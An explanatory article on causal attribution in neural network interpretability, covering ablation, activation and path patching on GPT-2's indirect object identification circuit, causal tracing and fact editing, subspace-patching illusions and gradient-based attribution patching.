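# Local and global causal attribution in neural network interpretability

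## What does it mean to say that part of a network caused an output?

Interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks turn inputs into outputs. A training procedure, not a programmer, sets the millions or billions of numbers inside such a network, so nobody can look up what its parts are for. Causal attribution is the branch of the field concerned with identifying which internal parts made a network produce an output, and how much each contributed. Some of its results hold for one prompt, some for the average over a set of prompts, and some are meant to describe the network on any input. Researchers usually mark the difference with the words "local" and "global", but they use these words in more than one way.

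### The parts of a transformer

Most of the evidence comes from transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To predict the next token, it computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function converts these logits into probabilities. Researchers often track a logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus that of a chosen wrong one. For example, after the words "The Eiffel Tower is in", they might track the logit of "Paris" minus that of "Rome".

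Between tokens and logits, the network keeps one vector, a long list of numbers, for each position in the text. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, a Google DeepMind study of a language model with seven billion parameters, write what a layer does to that vector as

z(l) = z(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

where z(l) is the vector after layer l, a(l) is the output of the layer's attention block and m(l) the output of its MLP block. A layer only ever adds; it can cancel what an earlier layer wrote only by adding the opposite. The residual stream is this running sum, which every layer reads from and adds to.

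An attention block consists of several attention heads that run in parallel. For each position, a head computes how much weight to put on that position and on each earlier one, then brings in information from them in proportion to those weights. No other part of the network moves information between positions. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) block works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix. Each number between the two multiplications is a neuron. After the last layer, the network rescales the summed vector and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix to produce the logits.

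A component is any part of the network that an analyst treats as one unit, such as an attention head, an MLP block or a neuron. Its activation is the value or vector it computes on a given input. Activations change with the prompt, while the weights, which are learned during training, stay the same. Much of the difficulty in generalizing from one prompt to the whole model comes from this difference.

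### Interventions and effects

The obvious way to find out whether a component matters is to change it. An intervention is a deliberate change to an activation or a weight, after which the rest of the network runs as usual. The standard notation for setting the variable Z to the value z′ is do(Z = z′). *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) describes this as replacing the function that normally computes Z with a constant and leaving every other function in the network unchanged.

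An ablation is an intervention that removes a component's contribution. The network still needs a value in that place to run, so in practice ablation replaces the component's activation with zero, an average, or its activation on another input. The last of these is called activation patching. The replacement can introduce new information. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes an image recognition example in which experimenters blanked out regions of a photograph of a flatworm. Whichever regions they chose, the network gave a wrong answer, such as "crossword", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling". It seems to have responded to the pattern of the blanks.

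An attribution is a number that represents how much a component contributed to an output or to another component. Researchers can compute attributions from interventions, derivatives or weights, and the results may differ.

Even with interventions alone, there is more than one quantity to measure. McGrath and colleagues define the total effect of changing Z from z to z′ as

TE = Y(u | do(Z = z′)) − Y(u | do(Z = z))

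where Y is the output of interest, such as a logit, and u is the context, which for a language model means the prompt. Everything downstream of Z recomputes, so the change can spread by any path. For the direct effect, the experimenter makes the same change to Z but holds all the other components at the values they had in the normal run. The change can then reach Y only by the straight path from Z. In a transformer that path is the residual stream, so only a component at the last position in the text can have a direct effect on the prediction of the next token. Anything at an earlier position has to act through at least one attention head. The indirect effect is the part that travels through other components.

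A toy model from the same study shows how much the direct and total effects can differ. The output is y = x + f, where x normally equals u, and f is a backup that adds nothing while x has its normal value and adds u when x has any other. If x is set to zero while f is held at its normal value of zero, y drops from u to 0, so the direct effect is −u. If f is free to respond, y stays at u, so the total effect is zero. Both figures are correct, so it would be misleading to say that x does nothing.

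In a linear model, the direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020) was an early application of these ideas to gender bias in language models. It found that for the leading attention heads of GPT-2 small, the two effects add up to the total only approximately.

The term "total effect" is also used both for single prompts and for averages. McGrath and colleagues define it for one prompt, while *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) follows the older literature on causal mediation and defines it as a difference between expected values. Two papers can therefore report a total effect for the same head, one measured on a single prompt and the other averaged over a dataset.

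### One small network, worked in full

Suppose a network's output is y = min(1, a + b), the sum of two components' activations, capped at 1. On prompt P, a = 0.8 and b = 0. On prompt Q, both are 0.8. Removing a component means setting its activation to zero.

| | Prompt P | Prompt Q |
|---|---|---|
| Output y | 0.8 | 1 |
| Cost of removing a | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Cost of removing b | 0 | 0.2 |
| Cost of removing both | 0.8 | 1 |
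| Gradient of y in a | 1 | 0 |
| Weight on a | 1 | 1 |

On prompt P, only component a contributes, so removing it eliminates the whole output, a drop of 0.8. On prompt Q, the other component produces 0.8 alone, so removing a lowers the output by only 0.2. The average drop is 0.5, which matches neither prompt. This average depends as much on the mix of prompts as on the network. With nine prompts like P for every one like Q, it would be 0.74, and with the proportions reversed, it would be 0.26.

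The gradient is the rate at which y changes when a changes by a tiny amount. On P, the gradient is 1. On Q, the sum is 1.6, well above the ceiling, so a tiny change in a doesn't affect y and the gradient is 0, even though removing a would lower y by 0.2. How often gradients mislead in this way in real models is a separate question. The weight on a is 1 on every prompt.

On Q, the effects of removing each component alone sum to 0.4, but removing both has an effect of 1. The other 0.6 is a joint effect, which arises because each component compensates when only the other is removed. A list with one score per component has no entry for this joint effect. In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) proved a general version of this limitation for the five attribution methods they compared, which score the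 features of an input. For any of these methods, the scores of every subset of features add up to the effect of removing that subset if and only if the model behaves linearly. Components of real language models also have such joint effects.

The replacement value matters even here. Since a is 0.8 on both prompts, its average is also 0.8, so ablating a by replacing it with its average has no effect on either prompt. Setting a to zero measures what its presence contributes, whereas setting it to its average measures only what its variation between prompts contributes, and a does not vary here.

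### What "local" can mean

The drop of 0.2 on Q from removing a is local because it holds for one input. The gradient of 0 on Q is also local in a second way, since it holds only for small changes around that input. The weight of 1 is local because it describes a single direct connection, from a into the sum, and leaves out the ceiling applied afterwards. A measure can be local in one of these ways and not in another. Removing a is a large change, even though the resulting drop is specific to one input. The weight covers only one connection, but it is the same for every input.

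The literature uses "local" and "global" in more than one sense. Ancona and colleagues call an attribution "local" if it describes the effect of infinitesimal changes around an input, and "global" if it describes the effect of a feature relative to a baseline. Their example is a forecast of capital from two investments, C = 1.05 x₁ + 10 x₂. The derivatives are 1.05 and 10, so an investor with a spare dollar should put it into the second investment. But if the investor has 100,000 dollars in the first and 1,000 in the second, the first contributes 105,000 dollars to the total and the second only 10,000, so the ranking reverses. The distinction is useful, but both kinds of attribution concern one input at a time, and a reader could easily take "global attribution" to mean that a finding carries over to other inputs. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) adopts the same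 definitions, with a warning that they differ from another set in use.

Naming the inputs that a causal claim covers makes it clearer where the claim applies. In the small network, the scale from local to global claims is as follows.

- A single-input claim says what caused the output on one particular input. On Q, removing a costs 0.2.
- An average claim gives the mean effect over a chosen set of inputs. Over P and Q together, removing a costs 0.5.
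- A claim about a region covers every input that meets a stated condition, including inputs that nobody has tried. Wherever a and b are not negative and their sum is at most 1, removing a costs exactly a.
- A global claim covers all the network's inputs. If a and b are never negative, removing a always costs min(1, a + b) − min(1, b).

An average claim differs in kind from a global claim. Testing more prompts gives a better estimate of the average, but the average still doesn't describe each prompt, or kinds of prompts that the sample left out. In the example, the formula supports both the region claim and the global claim, and anyone can read it. A language model also has a formula, in the sense that its weights and architecture fix its output on every input, but that formula is far too long to be an explanation.

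Some researchers hope to reach global claims by studying single inputs. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split the weight matrices of a language model with 67 million parameters into simple pieces. They train the pieces so that as few as possible are necessary on any one input, and so that those few suffice whatever happens to the rest. They write that the resulting accounts of single inputs "should aggregate appropriately into more global descriptions" of the algorithm the network has learned. This hypothesis about how single-input claims combine needs its own evidence.

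### Pearl's three levels of causal question

A claim can go beyond its evidence in the kind of causal question it answers, as well as in scope. The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels, and his *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) gives everyday examples of each. Questions of association are about what an observation indicates, such as whether a customer who buys toothpaste tends to buy floss. Questions of intervention are about what would follow from an action, such as doubling the price. Counterfactual questions are about how a past event would have gone under different conditions, such as whether it was the aspirin that stopped my headache.

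Answers at one level of Pearl's causal hierarchy do not settle questions at the levels above it. Sales records alone cannot show how doubling a price would affect sales, because customers may react to the change. Nor can a controlled drug trial show what would have happened to a particular treated patient without the drug, because, as Pearl points out, nobody can re-run the experiment on people who have already been treated.

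In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) apply the levels to interpretability and ask that each claim match the level of its evidence. Their running example is refusal, when a model declines to answer a harmful request. If a simple classifier can predict from one layer's activations whether the model will refuse, that association supports the claim that refusal is decodable from the layer, but not that the layer computes it. If researchers then overwrite the activations and the rate of refusal changes, they have evidence of the intervention's effect under the conditions they tested. They have not shown that they found *the* mechanism of refusal, or that the effect will hold under a new kind of attack. The counterfactual question is about a single event. It asks what change to the activations would have made the model refuse a particular prompt to which it gave a harmful answer.

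Pearl's levels and the scale of scope are separate, so a claim can be high on one and low on the other. The counterfactual about refusal belongs to Pearl's top level but covers only a single input. The average effect of an ablation over a thousand prompts is one level lower but covers far more inputs. Joshi and colleagues in effect recognise this, since they list inferring a general causal role from sensitivity on particular inputs as a separate error. They also warn against assuming that a circuit found to produce a behaviour is the only one that does.

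To see how common such gaps are, they ran a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, comparing the level of each claim's method with the level its wording suggests. Roughly half the claims could be read as saying more than the method supports. This figure is tentative because a language model, Claude Opus 4.5, made the initial annotations, which were checked against the original papers for only 12 of the 50. The coding scheme also assigns levels by verbs, so "encodes" can count as a counterfactual claim, though they acknowledge that many such verbs are only disciplinary habit. The study gives better evidence that claims are loosely worded than that the findings are false.

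### Which counterfactuals a rerun can settle

Joshi and colleagues go further and hold that counterfactual claims "remain largely unverifiable without controlled supervision". They use "counterfactual" to mean a claim about what the model would have output on the same prompt under an intervention that nobody observed. Such claims usually can't be verified when they concern a patient's headache, but their view is much too pessimistic about one large class of cases in neural networks.

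In an example from Joshi and colleagues, a model reads "The Eiffel Tower is in" and outputs "Paris". We can ask what it would have output if its activations at layer 5 had been those from the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Pearl answers such questions in three steps: infer the background conditions of the actual event from what was observed (abduction), make the change (action), and work out the result with the background held fixed (prediction). Joshi and colleagues object that activation patching performs only the action, because it lacks the structural model that the other steps require.

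But the logits don't have to be inferred. The experimenter has both the background condition, which is the prompt, and the structural model, which is the network itself. McGrath and colleagues note that in a neural network, unlike almost anything else that people study causally, "we know the causal model with complete certainty", down to the individual parameter. Geiger and colleagues stress that experimenters can also measure and manipulate a network's activations exactly. So an experimenter can run the Eiffel Tower prompt again, insert the Colosseum activations at layer 5, and read off the logits that the model would have produced, apart from rounding differences. Running the small network on Q without a similarly shows that its output would have been 0.8.

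Counterfactual claims about prompts can be tested in the same way. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tests claims that a particular edit to a prompt changes how often a model shows some behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. One such claim is that renaming a function's parameters from max/min to a/b affects whether the model misstates the function's range. The researchers make the edit and count the claim as true if the rate moves by at least 50 points and as false if it moves by at most 15. They do not treat their own written explanations of the behaviour as correct answers, because a compelling explanation may still be partly wrong or miss an important cause. Rerunning the model with the edit cannot check a full explanation of why the edit worked.

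Experimenters measure how often an output occurs because a language model usually picks its next token at random, in proportion to the probabilities, and rerunning the model with an edit does not by itself settle what a particular sampled text would have been. Suppose the probabilities are 0.5 for "Paris", 0.3 for "Lyon" and 0.2 for "Rome", and an edit changes them to 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. One way to sample is to draw a number between 0 and 1, then go down the list adding up probabilities until the total passes that number. A draw of 0.45 gives "Paris" before the edit. After the edit, the same draw gives "Lyon" if the list runs Paris, Lyon, Rome, and "Rome" if it runs Paris, Rome, Lyon. The probabilities are the same for both orders, so an experimenter cannot tell the orders apart by intervening on the probabilities.

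Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, make the general point that two descriptions of a system can give the same results for every intervention but different counterfactuals. A researcher who knows the sampler and saved its random draw can replay both, but one who has only the text must assume a sampling mechanism. Ravfogel and colleagues assume one that adds independent random noise to each logit and picks the token with the largest total. They infer noise that fits the observed text, then use the same noise to generate the text again from the altered model. They present this mechanism as a natural choice with precedent in research on decision-making, not as the only one compatible with the data.

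When a model acts on the outside world, saving its random draws is no longer enough to answer a counterfactual question. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) examines what would have happened if the user had given a different instruction to a language model that controls another system. Researchers can rerun the model's decoding with its original noise, but they have to estimate the environment's chance events from the record of what happened, so the accuracy of the answer depends on that estimate.

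Other counterfactuals can't be tested simply by rerunning the network, because they don't specify what to change. To answer "Would the model have refused if it had recognised the request as harmful?", somebody first has to decide which activations amount to recognising harm. As Joshi and colleagues argue, a direction in activation space that reliably shifts refusal may carry several concepts at once. Rerunning the network with that direction altered measures the effect of altering the direction, whichever concepts it represents. More generally, Geiger and colleagues point out that in an obvious sense all the low-level causal facts about a network are already known, and the open question is when a simpler description in human terms is faithful to them.

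Knowing exactly what the output would have been without a component doesn't always settle what caused it. Suppose we want to know which component was responsible for the output on Q being above 0.7. The output would have been 0.8 without component a, 0.8 without component b, and 0 without both. Neither component was needed on its own, so these results leave open which was responsible. McGrath and colleagues encounter this problem in a real model, where one layer may make up for the loss of another. It is unclear whether the responsible part is the layer that produced the effect in the intact network or the parts that would have compensated for its loss. They suggest that the philosophical theory of actual causality, which deals with cases of this kind, may help.

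## What does changing one component show?

Many causal claims about language models rest on activation patching, in which the experimenter reruns the model with one component's activation replaced by its activation on another input. People can easily infer more from the results than the experiment supports.

### Three runs on one pair of prompts

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, performs indirect object identification (IOI). In this task, the model should continue a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the name that appears only once. The logit difference is the logit of "Mary" minus that of "John". It averaged 3.56 across 100,000 sentences of this type, and a difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times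 as probable as the wrong one.

Patching needs a second prompt that differs in a controlled way. Changing one word gives "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", where the right answer is "John". The experiment takes three runs.

1. In the clean run, the model processes the first prompt, and the experimenter saves its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the model processes the second prompt, and the experimenter saves those activations too.
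3. In the patched run, the model processes the first prompt again, but the experimenter overwrites the chosen component's activation with the one from the corrupted run. Everything downstream recomputes.

The result is the change in logit difference between the clean run and the patched run, with "Mary" still counted as the right answer.

Wang and colleagues did this with four heads in layers 7 and 8, patching all four at once. They call them S-Inhibition heads because their output makes later heads put less weight on the repeated name, the subject (S) of the second clause. In this experiment, replacing the four heads' outputs with those from prompts like the second one changed the average logit difference from 3.55 to −3.16. The model now favoured "John" as the recipient, although the input still had John giving the drink.

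The second prompt changes both which name is repeated and whether that name came first or second in the opening clause. Wang and colleagues separated the two changes by patching from other variants. The table applies their variants to the example sentence, but the numbers are averages over their dataset.

| Source of the four heads' outputs | Repeated name | Its place in the opening clause | Logit difference |
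|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John … John gave (clean) | John | second | 3.55 |
| Alice and Bob … Bob gave | unrelated | second | 2.45 |
| John and Mary … Mary gave | Mary | second | 1.77 |
| John and Mary … John gave | John | first | −0.99 |
| Alice and Bob … Alice gave | unrelated | first | −1.96 |
| Mary and John … Mary gave | Mary | first | −3.16 |

Changing the place alone lowers the logit difference by 4.54, while changing the name alone lowers it by 1.78. The heads' output therefore carries information about both, but the place matters more. Someone who patched only from "John and Mary … Mary gave" would have found a modest effect and could easily have concluded that these heads mainly track names.

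In practice, researchers sweep across layers, positions and prompt pairs instead of reporting a single patch (*PatchLens*, 2026). This takes a lot of compute because every component needs its own run (Li and Subramani, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, 2026).

### Noising and denoising

The experiment above puts a corrupted activation into a clean run, which researchers call noising. Denoising reverses this by running the model on the corrupted prompt and restoring one component to its clean value. According to *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024), noising tests whether an activation is necessary to maintain a behaviour, and denoising tests whether it is sufficient to restore it.

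Both quantities come from causal mediation analysis, which measures how much of a cause's effect passes through a given intermediate variable. Here the cause is the change of prompt, and the intermediate variable is the component M. Let x be the clean prompt and x′ the corrupted one, and let Y(x, M(x′)) be the output on x when M has the value it takes on x′. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, then define

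noising: NIE = Y(x, M(x)) − Y(x, M(x′))

denoising: PIE = Y(x′, M(x)) − Y(x′, M(x′))

NIE stands for natural indirect effect and PIE for pure indirect effect. These names are misleading because, as Vaidyanathan and colleagues note, what Pearl called the natural indirect effect is the denoising quantity in this notation. The word "indirect" can also mislead. Each quantity is an indirect effect of changing the prompt but a total effect of changing the component, since everything downstream of the component can change in response.

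For the pair of prompts that differs in one word, noising the four S-Inhibition heads lowers the average logit difference from 3.55 to −3.16, an effect of 6.71. The corrupted prompt is also an IOI sentence, with the names in opposite roles, so its own logit difference should average about −3.55. Changing the whole prompt should therefore lower the logit difference by about 7.1, only slightly more than patching the four heads does. Because the two prompts mirror each other, denoising should also have an average effect of about 6.71.

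The two directions usually give different results. Heimersheim and Nanda explain why with two small circuits in which A and B feed into C. In both, every component is 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one.

| | Noising A alone | Denoising A alone |
|---|---|---|
| C = A AND B | C falls from 1 to 0 | C stays at 0 |
| C = A OR B | C stays at 1 | C rises from 0 to 1 |

Noising finds both inputs of the AND circuit and misses both inputs of the OR circuit, while denoising does the opposite. So a component can contribute to the output and still fail a test of necessity. This happens in GPT-2 small, where backup heads take over if an experimenter disables the heads that normally copy the right name.

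A positive denoising result also needs careful interpretation, because a late component's clean activation already contains the results of everything that fed into it. Even if restoring that activation brings back the right answer, earlier components may have been essential to computing it. The component is "sufficient" only in the sense that it is sufficient given a value that the rest of the clean run supplied.

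### Path patching

Activation patching shows that a component affects the output, but not by which route. If patching head A changes the output, A may act on the logits directly or by changing what a later head B does. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching, which isolates one route from a sending head to a receiver. The receiver can be the input of another head or the final residual stream.

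1. Run the model on the original prompt and on a second prompt, and save the activations of both.
2. Run the original prompt again with the sending head set to its value from the second prompt and every other head frozen at its original value. Record what the receiver would compute under these conditions.
3. Run the original prompt once more with only the receiver set to the recorded value. Let everything after it recompute, and measure the logit difference.

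Freezing the other heads blocks any route that passes through them. When the receiver is the final residual stream, the result is the sending head's direct effect on the logits. Wang and colleagues let the MLP blocks recompute, so this "direct" effect includes influence that passes through those blocks. A stricter definition would hold all other components fixed.

For the second prompt, Wang and colleagues replaced the names with three unrelated ones, as in "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to". Only a few heads in the last layers had large direct effects. Patching three of them sharply lowered the logit difference. These heads put most of their attention weight on the right name and copy it to the output, so they named them Name Mover heads. Patching two others raised the logit difference, so those heads normally work against the right answer.

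They then made the Name Mover heads' queries the receiver. Queries are the vectors that determine which earlier positions a head puts weight on. This way, they found the four S-Inhibition heads. When they patched only the routes from those four heads to the queries, the Name Mover heads moved weight from "Mary" to the first "John". This is much more specific evidence than the drop of 6.71, because it shows where the influence goes and what it changes there.

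### What to put in the component's place

Experimenters can also replace an activation with zero (zero ablation) or with its average over a reference set of prompts (mean ablation). As the small two-component network showed, zero ablation measures what a component's presence contributes, while mean ablation measures only what its variation contributes. Noising, also called resampling ablation, measures what the difference between two particular prompts contributes.

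Wang and colleagues found zero ablation noisy. They suggest that later components may rely on a head's average output as a constant, in which case deleting it causes damage unrelated to the task. They instead used mean ablation, replacing each head's output with its average over sentences with three unrelated names. Every IOI sentence repeats a name, so an average over IOI sentences would have kept the information that a repetition exists. They computed the averages separately for each sentence template, so that the average at each position kept the grammar of that position.

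Resampling is the most selective of the three. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" finds components that respond to the change of person. It does not find components that detect that the prompt is about a political leader or that the answer should be a country, since both prompts share those features. They recommend resampling in most situations, partly because it allows this control and partly because it tends to disturb the model less.

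All three can put the model into a state that it never enters on its own. Suppose a head writes +1 along some direction on half the prompts and −1 on the other half. Its mean is 0, which the head never writes, so later components' responses to it may be poor evidence of how they normally behave. A resampled activation occurs naturally, but not together with the rest of the clean run. In the patched IOI run, four heads carry the signal for one sentence while the rest of the residual stream still carries the signal for the other.

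The choice of ablation method matters more in some cases than in others. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) warn that it can change which circuit a search finds for the same model and task. But Li and Subramani repeated their zero-ablation experiments on five models with mean ablation, and their conclusions held.

### Causal tracing and where to edit a fact

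The best-known early use of denoising is causal tracing, which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* to look for stored facts. Their clean prompts were statements such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", with the answer "Seattle". They corrupted each prompt by adding random noise to the vectors that represent the subject, here "The Space Needle", instead of writing a second prompt. They then restored one clean activation at a time and measured how much the probability of the right answer recovered.

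In GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points over 1,000 facts. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 points. At the same token, restoring MLP outputs in the middle layers recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. Meng and colleagues inferred that middle-layer MLP blocks recall facts about the subject. They tested this by changing the weights of one such block with a method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), and could make the model state a chosen falsehood, such as that the Space Needle is in Paris.

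Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, found that tracing effects barely predict where edits to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, will succeed. For each of 652 facts known to the model, they compared the tracing effect at each layer with the success of an edit there. They scored each edit by how much it raised the false answer's probability, as a fraction of the largest possible increase. If tracing showed where to edit, edits would work better where the tracing effect was larger. At layer 6, the usual place to edit, the correlation was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8%.

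That comparison is less decisive than it looks, because ROME scored above 96% on average at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across all the conditions, the choice of layer explained much less of the variation in editing success, 58.5% on average, and tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. They found similar results with a second model, a second dataset and a different localization method, so the negative finding is fairly secure for simple facts in models of this size.

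Meng and colleagues found that the layers with the largest average tracing effect were also good layers to edit on average. The relationship disappeared when Hase and colleagues looked at individual facts. In their view, tracing correctly shows where information is carried during a run, but this does not show where changing weights will best override that information. They hypothesize that "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

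As a guide to method, this work is now mainly of historical interest. Heimersheim and Nanda reported in 2024 that few researchers still corrupted prompts with random noise. The result is very sensitive to the amount of noise, and with slightly less noise than Meng and colleagues used, the model can recover the right answer without any patch.

### Patching a direction instead of a component

One component can carry several kinds of information, so researchers also patch a single direction in its activation space. They move the activation along a unit vector v until its projection on v matches its value in the other run, without changing anything perpendicular to v. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that such a patch can have the expected effect through a pathway that the network does not normally use.

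Their example is a network that copies a number t to its output. It has three hidden units with activations (t, 0, t), and the output is 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃. Only h₃ carries the signal to the output. The unit h₁ varies with the input but has no connection to the output, while h₂ could affect the output but is always 0. On input 1, the activations are (1, 0, 1). Patching from the run on input 5 along the direction that combines h₁ and h₂ equally changes them to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 0 + 4 + 1 = 5. Patching h₃ alone also gives 5, so the output does not show which of the two directions the network uses. The first patch changes the output because the runs differ in h₁, and moving h₁ and h₂ together activates h₂, which is 0 in every unpatched run.

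Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small. They used distributed alignment search, a method that trains a direction so that patching along it changes the output in the intended way. They trained directions for the position of the repeated name in IOI sentences. They did this in the neurons of the layer 8 MLP block, which Wang and colleagues had found to play no significant part in the task, and in the residual stream just after that block. The table gives the average percentage by which each patch reduced the logit difference between the two names. At 100% the names have equal logits, and above 100% the wrong name has the higher logit.

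| What the patch replaces | MLP neurons | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| That direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

The "disconnected part" is the part that the output matrix maps to zero in the MLP block, and the part that cannot affect the queries of the Name Mover heads in the residual stream. In the MLP block, most of the effect depended on this part, and patching all the neurons slightly helped the model. In the residual stream, the three results roughly agreed. Makelov and colleagues also replaced the MLP block's weights with random matrices and still found a direction with a strong effect, even though random weights cannot encode anything about names.

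They suggest this also explains the editing result. A ROME edit is approximately equivalent to intervening along one direction of an MLP block's neurons, so it can work by activating a dormant route even if the block doesn't store the fact.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) rejected the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They tested h₃, the unit that really carries the signal in the copying network, by removing its disconnected part. Part of that direction also multiplies to zero, and without it the patch from 5 into 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would reject the correct answer. They also objected that the MLP direction made the model switch names in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find any structure. In a parallel experiment on facts, each direction was trained on a single pair, so they would expect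 it to work only on that pair.

Wu and colleagues are right that the test can fail, and Makelov and colleagues note that the labels in the copying network are artificial, since rotating its hidden layer swaps the roles of the directions. But the results for the whole MLP block and for random weights do not depend on that test. The two groups also agree on the main result for GPT-2 small. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, patching switched the name about 70% of the time in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP block. They still disagree about whether a route that only the intervention activates is a discovery about the network or an artefact. It is an artefact if the claim is about what the network does without intervention.

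Later work treats this problem as one case of a broader one. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) defines a hidden pathway as any part of a network inactive on natural activations in a given context but able to influence behaviour under an intervention. An unnatural activation can also be harmless, for example if later layers ignore the unusual part. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) tests whether researchers can tell harmful cases from harmless ones by adding known pathways to a pretrained model. Because these pathways are known and have no effect on the ordinary test prompts, researchers can score methods meant to detect them.

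*reward-lens* (2026), a library for studying models that score other models' answers, includes a basic check. It flags a patched activation that lies unusually far from the component's normal range, and treats it as suspect if the patch also has a sizeable effect. A flag is only a reason to investigate further, because a real mechanism can also produce a large effect from an unusual activation.

### How far a patching result reaches

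A single patch measures only how much the logit difference on one prompt changes when a component is given the value it takes on another. Claiming that the component "stores" or "detects" something requires further evidence, such as the path patching and prompt variants in the IOI study.

The measured effect of changing a component depends on the metric. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a logit can raise a token's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. A logit difference can also improve because a patch damages the model in general and makes the wrong answer less likely. Wu and colleagues give an example in which a patch lowers the right name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025, which removes about half of the logit difference without changing the model's answer.

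When a patch is tested on many prompt pairs, its average effect and how often it changes the model's choice are separate results, and neither can be calculated from the other. In a single pair, removing more than 100% of the logit difference reverses the model's choice. Replacing the whole residual stream after layer 8 removed 123.6% of the difference on average, but the model switched to the other name in only 54.8% of cases.

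As Heimersheim and Nanda stress, the average covers only the kind of prompts tested. Extending it to other kinds requires new prompt pairs. Wang and colleagues tested whether the S-Inhibition heads' signal depends on how far into the text the names appear. They patched from sentences with longer openings, keeping the distance between the two mentions of the subject the same, and the logit difference was 3.57 instead of 3.56. This extends the claim to longer openings, but not to different distances between the two mentions.

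## Can gradients stand in for interventions?

Activation patching needs a separate forward pass, or run of the model, for every component. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) counts 2.7 billion neurons in Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, on a prompt of 1,024 tokens, with each neuron counted once per token position. Patching them all would take 2.7 billion forward passes for one pair of prompts. Researchers therefore often estimate the effects from gradients and patch only the components with the largest estimates.

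### Attribution patching

Let F(h) be the output score on a given prompt, such as a logit difference, as a function of one component's activation h. If patching changes h to h + δ, its exact effect is

Δ = F(h + δ) − F(h)

When δ is small enough, the graph of F is nearly straight between the two values, and the first-order Taylor approximation gives

Δ ≈ ∇F(h) · δ

The gradient ∇F(h) contains the rate at which the score changes with each number in h. The estimate multiplies each rate by the change in that number and adds up the products. Nanda introduced this shortcut for patching experiments in *Attribution Patching*. It uses one forward pass on each prompt to get the two activations, and one backward pass, from the score back through the network, to get the gradients for every component at once.

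Nanda calculates that for GPT-2 XL on a 100-token prompt, patching each attention head separately at each position takes 120,000 forward passes. Attribution patching takes about as much computation as four forward passes, or roughly 30,000 times less. Its estimate for a whole attention layer is the sum of its estimates for the layer's heads. This is convenient, but exact effects generally don't add up this way.

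How well the approximation works depends on what the experimenter patches. On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, Nanda found that it worked well for attention head outputs but poorly for the whole residual stream and the first MLP block. A single head's output is usually a small part of the residual stream, so patching it is a small change. Replacing the whole stream is a large change, and the rescaling step at the start of each later block responds to it nonlinearly.

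The approximation can also fail for a whole model. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compares attribution patching with activation patching in models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. In one of them, π0.5, the correlation between the two methods' effects was 0.089 and not statistically significant. For one type of instruction change, involving directions, attribution patching predicted the largest positive effect, but activation patching showed a negative effect.

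### Saturation and cancellation

The softmax inside an attention head can make a gradient greatly underestimate the effect of a patch. Suppose the weight that a head puts on one position is 1/(1 + e^(−s)), where s measures how well that position matches the query compared with the alternatives. If a patch lowers s from 6 to 0, the weight drops from 0.998 to 0.5, a change of 0.498. But at s = 6 the softmax is saturated, which means its output is so close to its limit that small changes in the input hardly affect it. The slope there is only 0.0025, so the linear estimate of the drop is 6 × 0.0025 = 0.015, or 3% of the true change.

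For the opposite patch, from s = 0 to s = 6, the linear estimate is too large. The slope at 0 is 0.25, so the estimated rise is 1.5, although a weight can never exceed 1.

Kramár and colleagues found that saturation causes many important queries and keys (the vectors that a head compares to set its attention weights) to rank far too low in the model Pythia-12B. They correct this by recomputing the attention weights exactly for each changed query or key and using the gradient only for the rest of the network. For all queries and keys together, this takes less compute than two additional forward passes.

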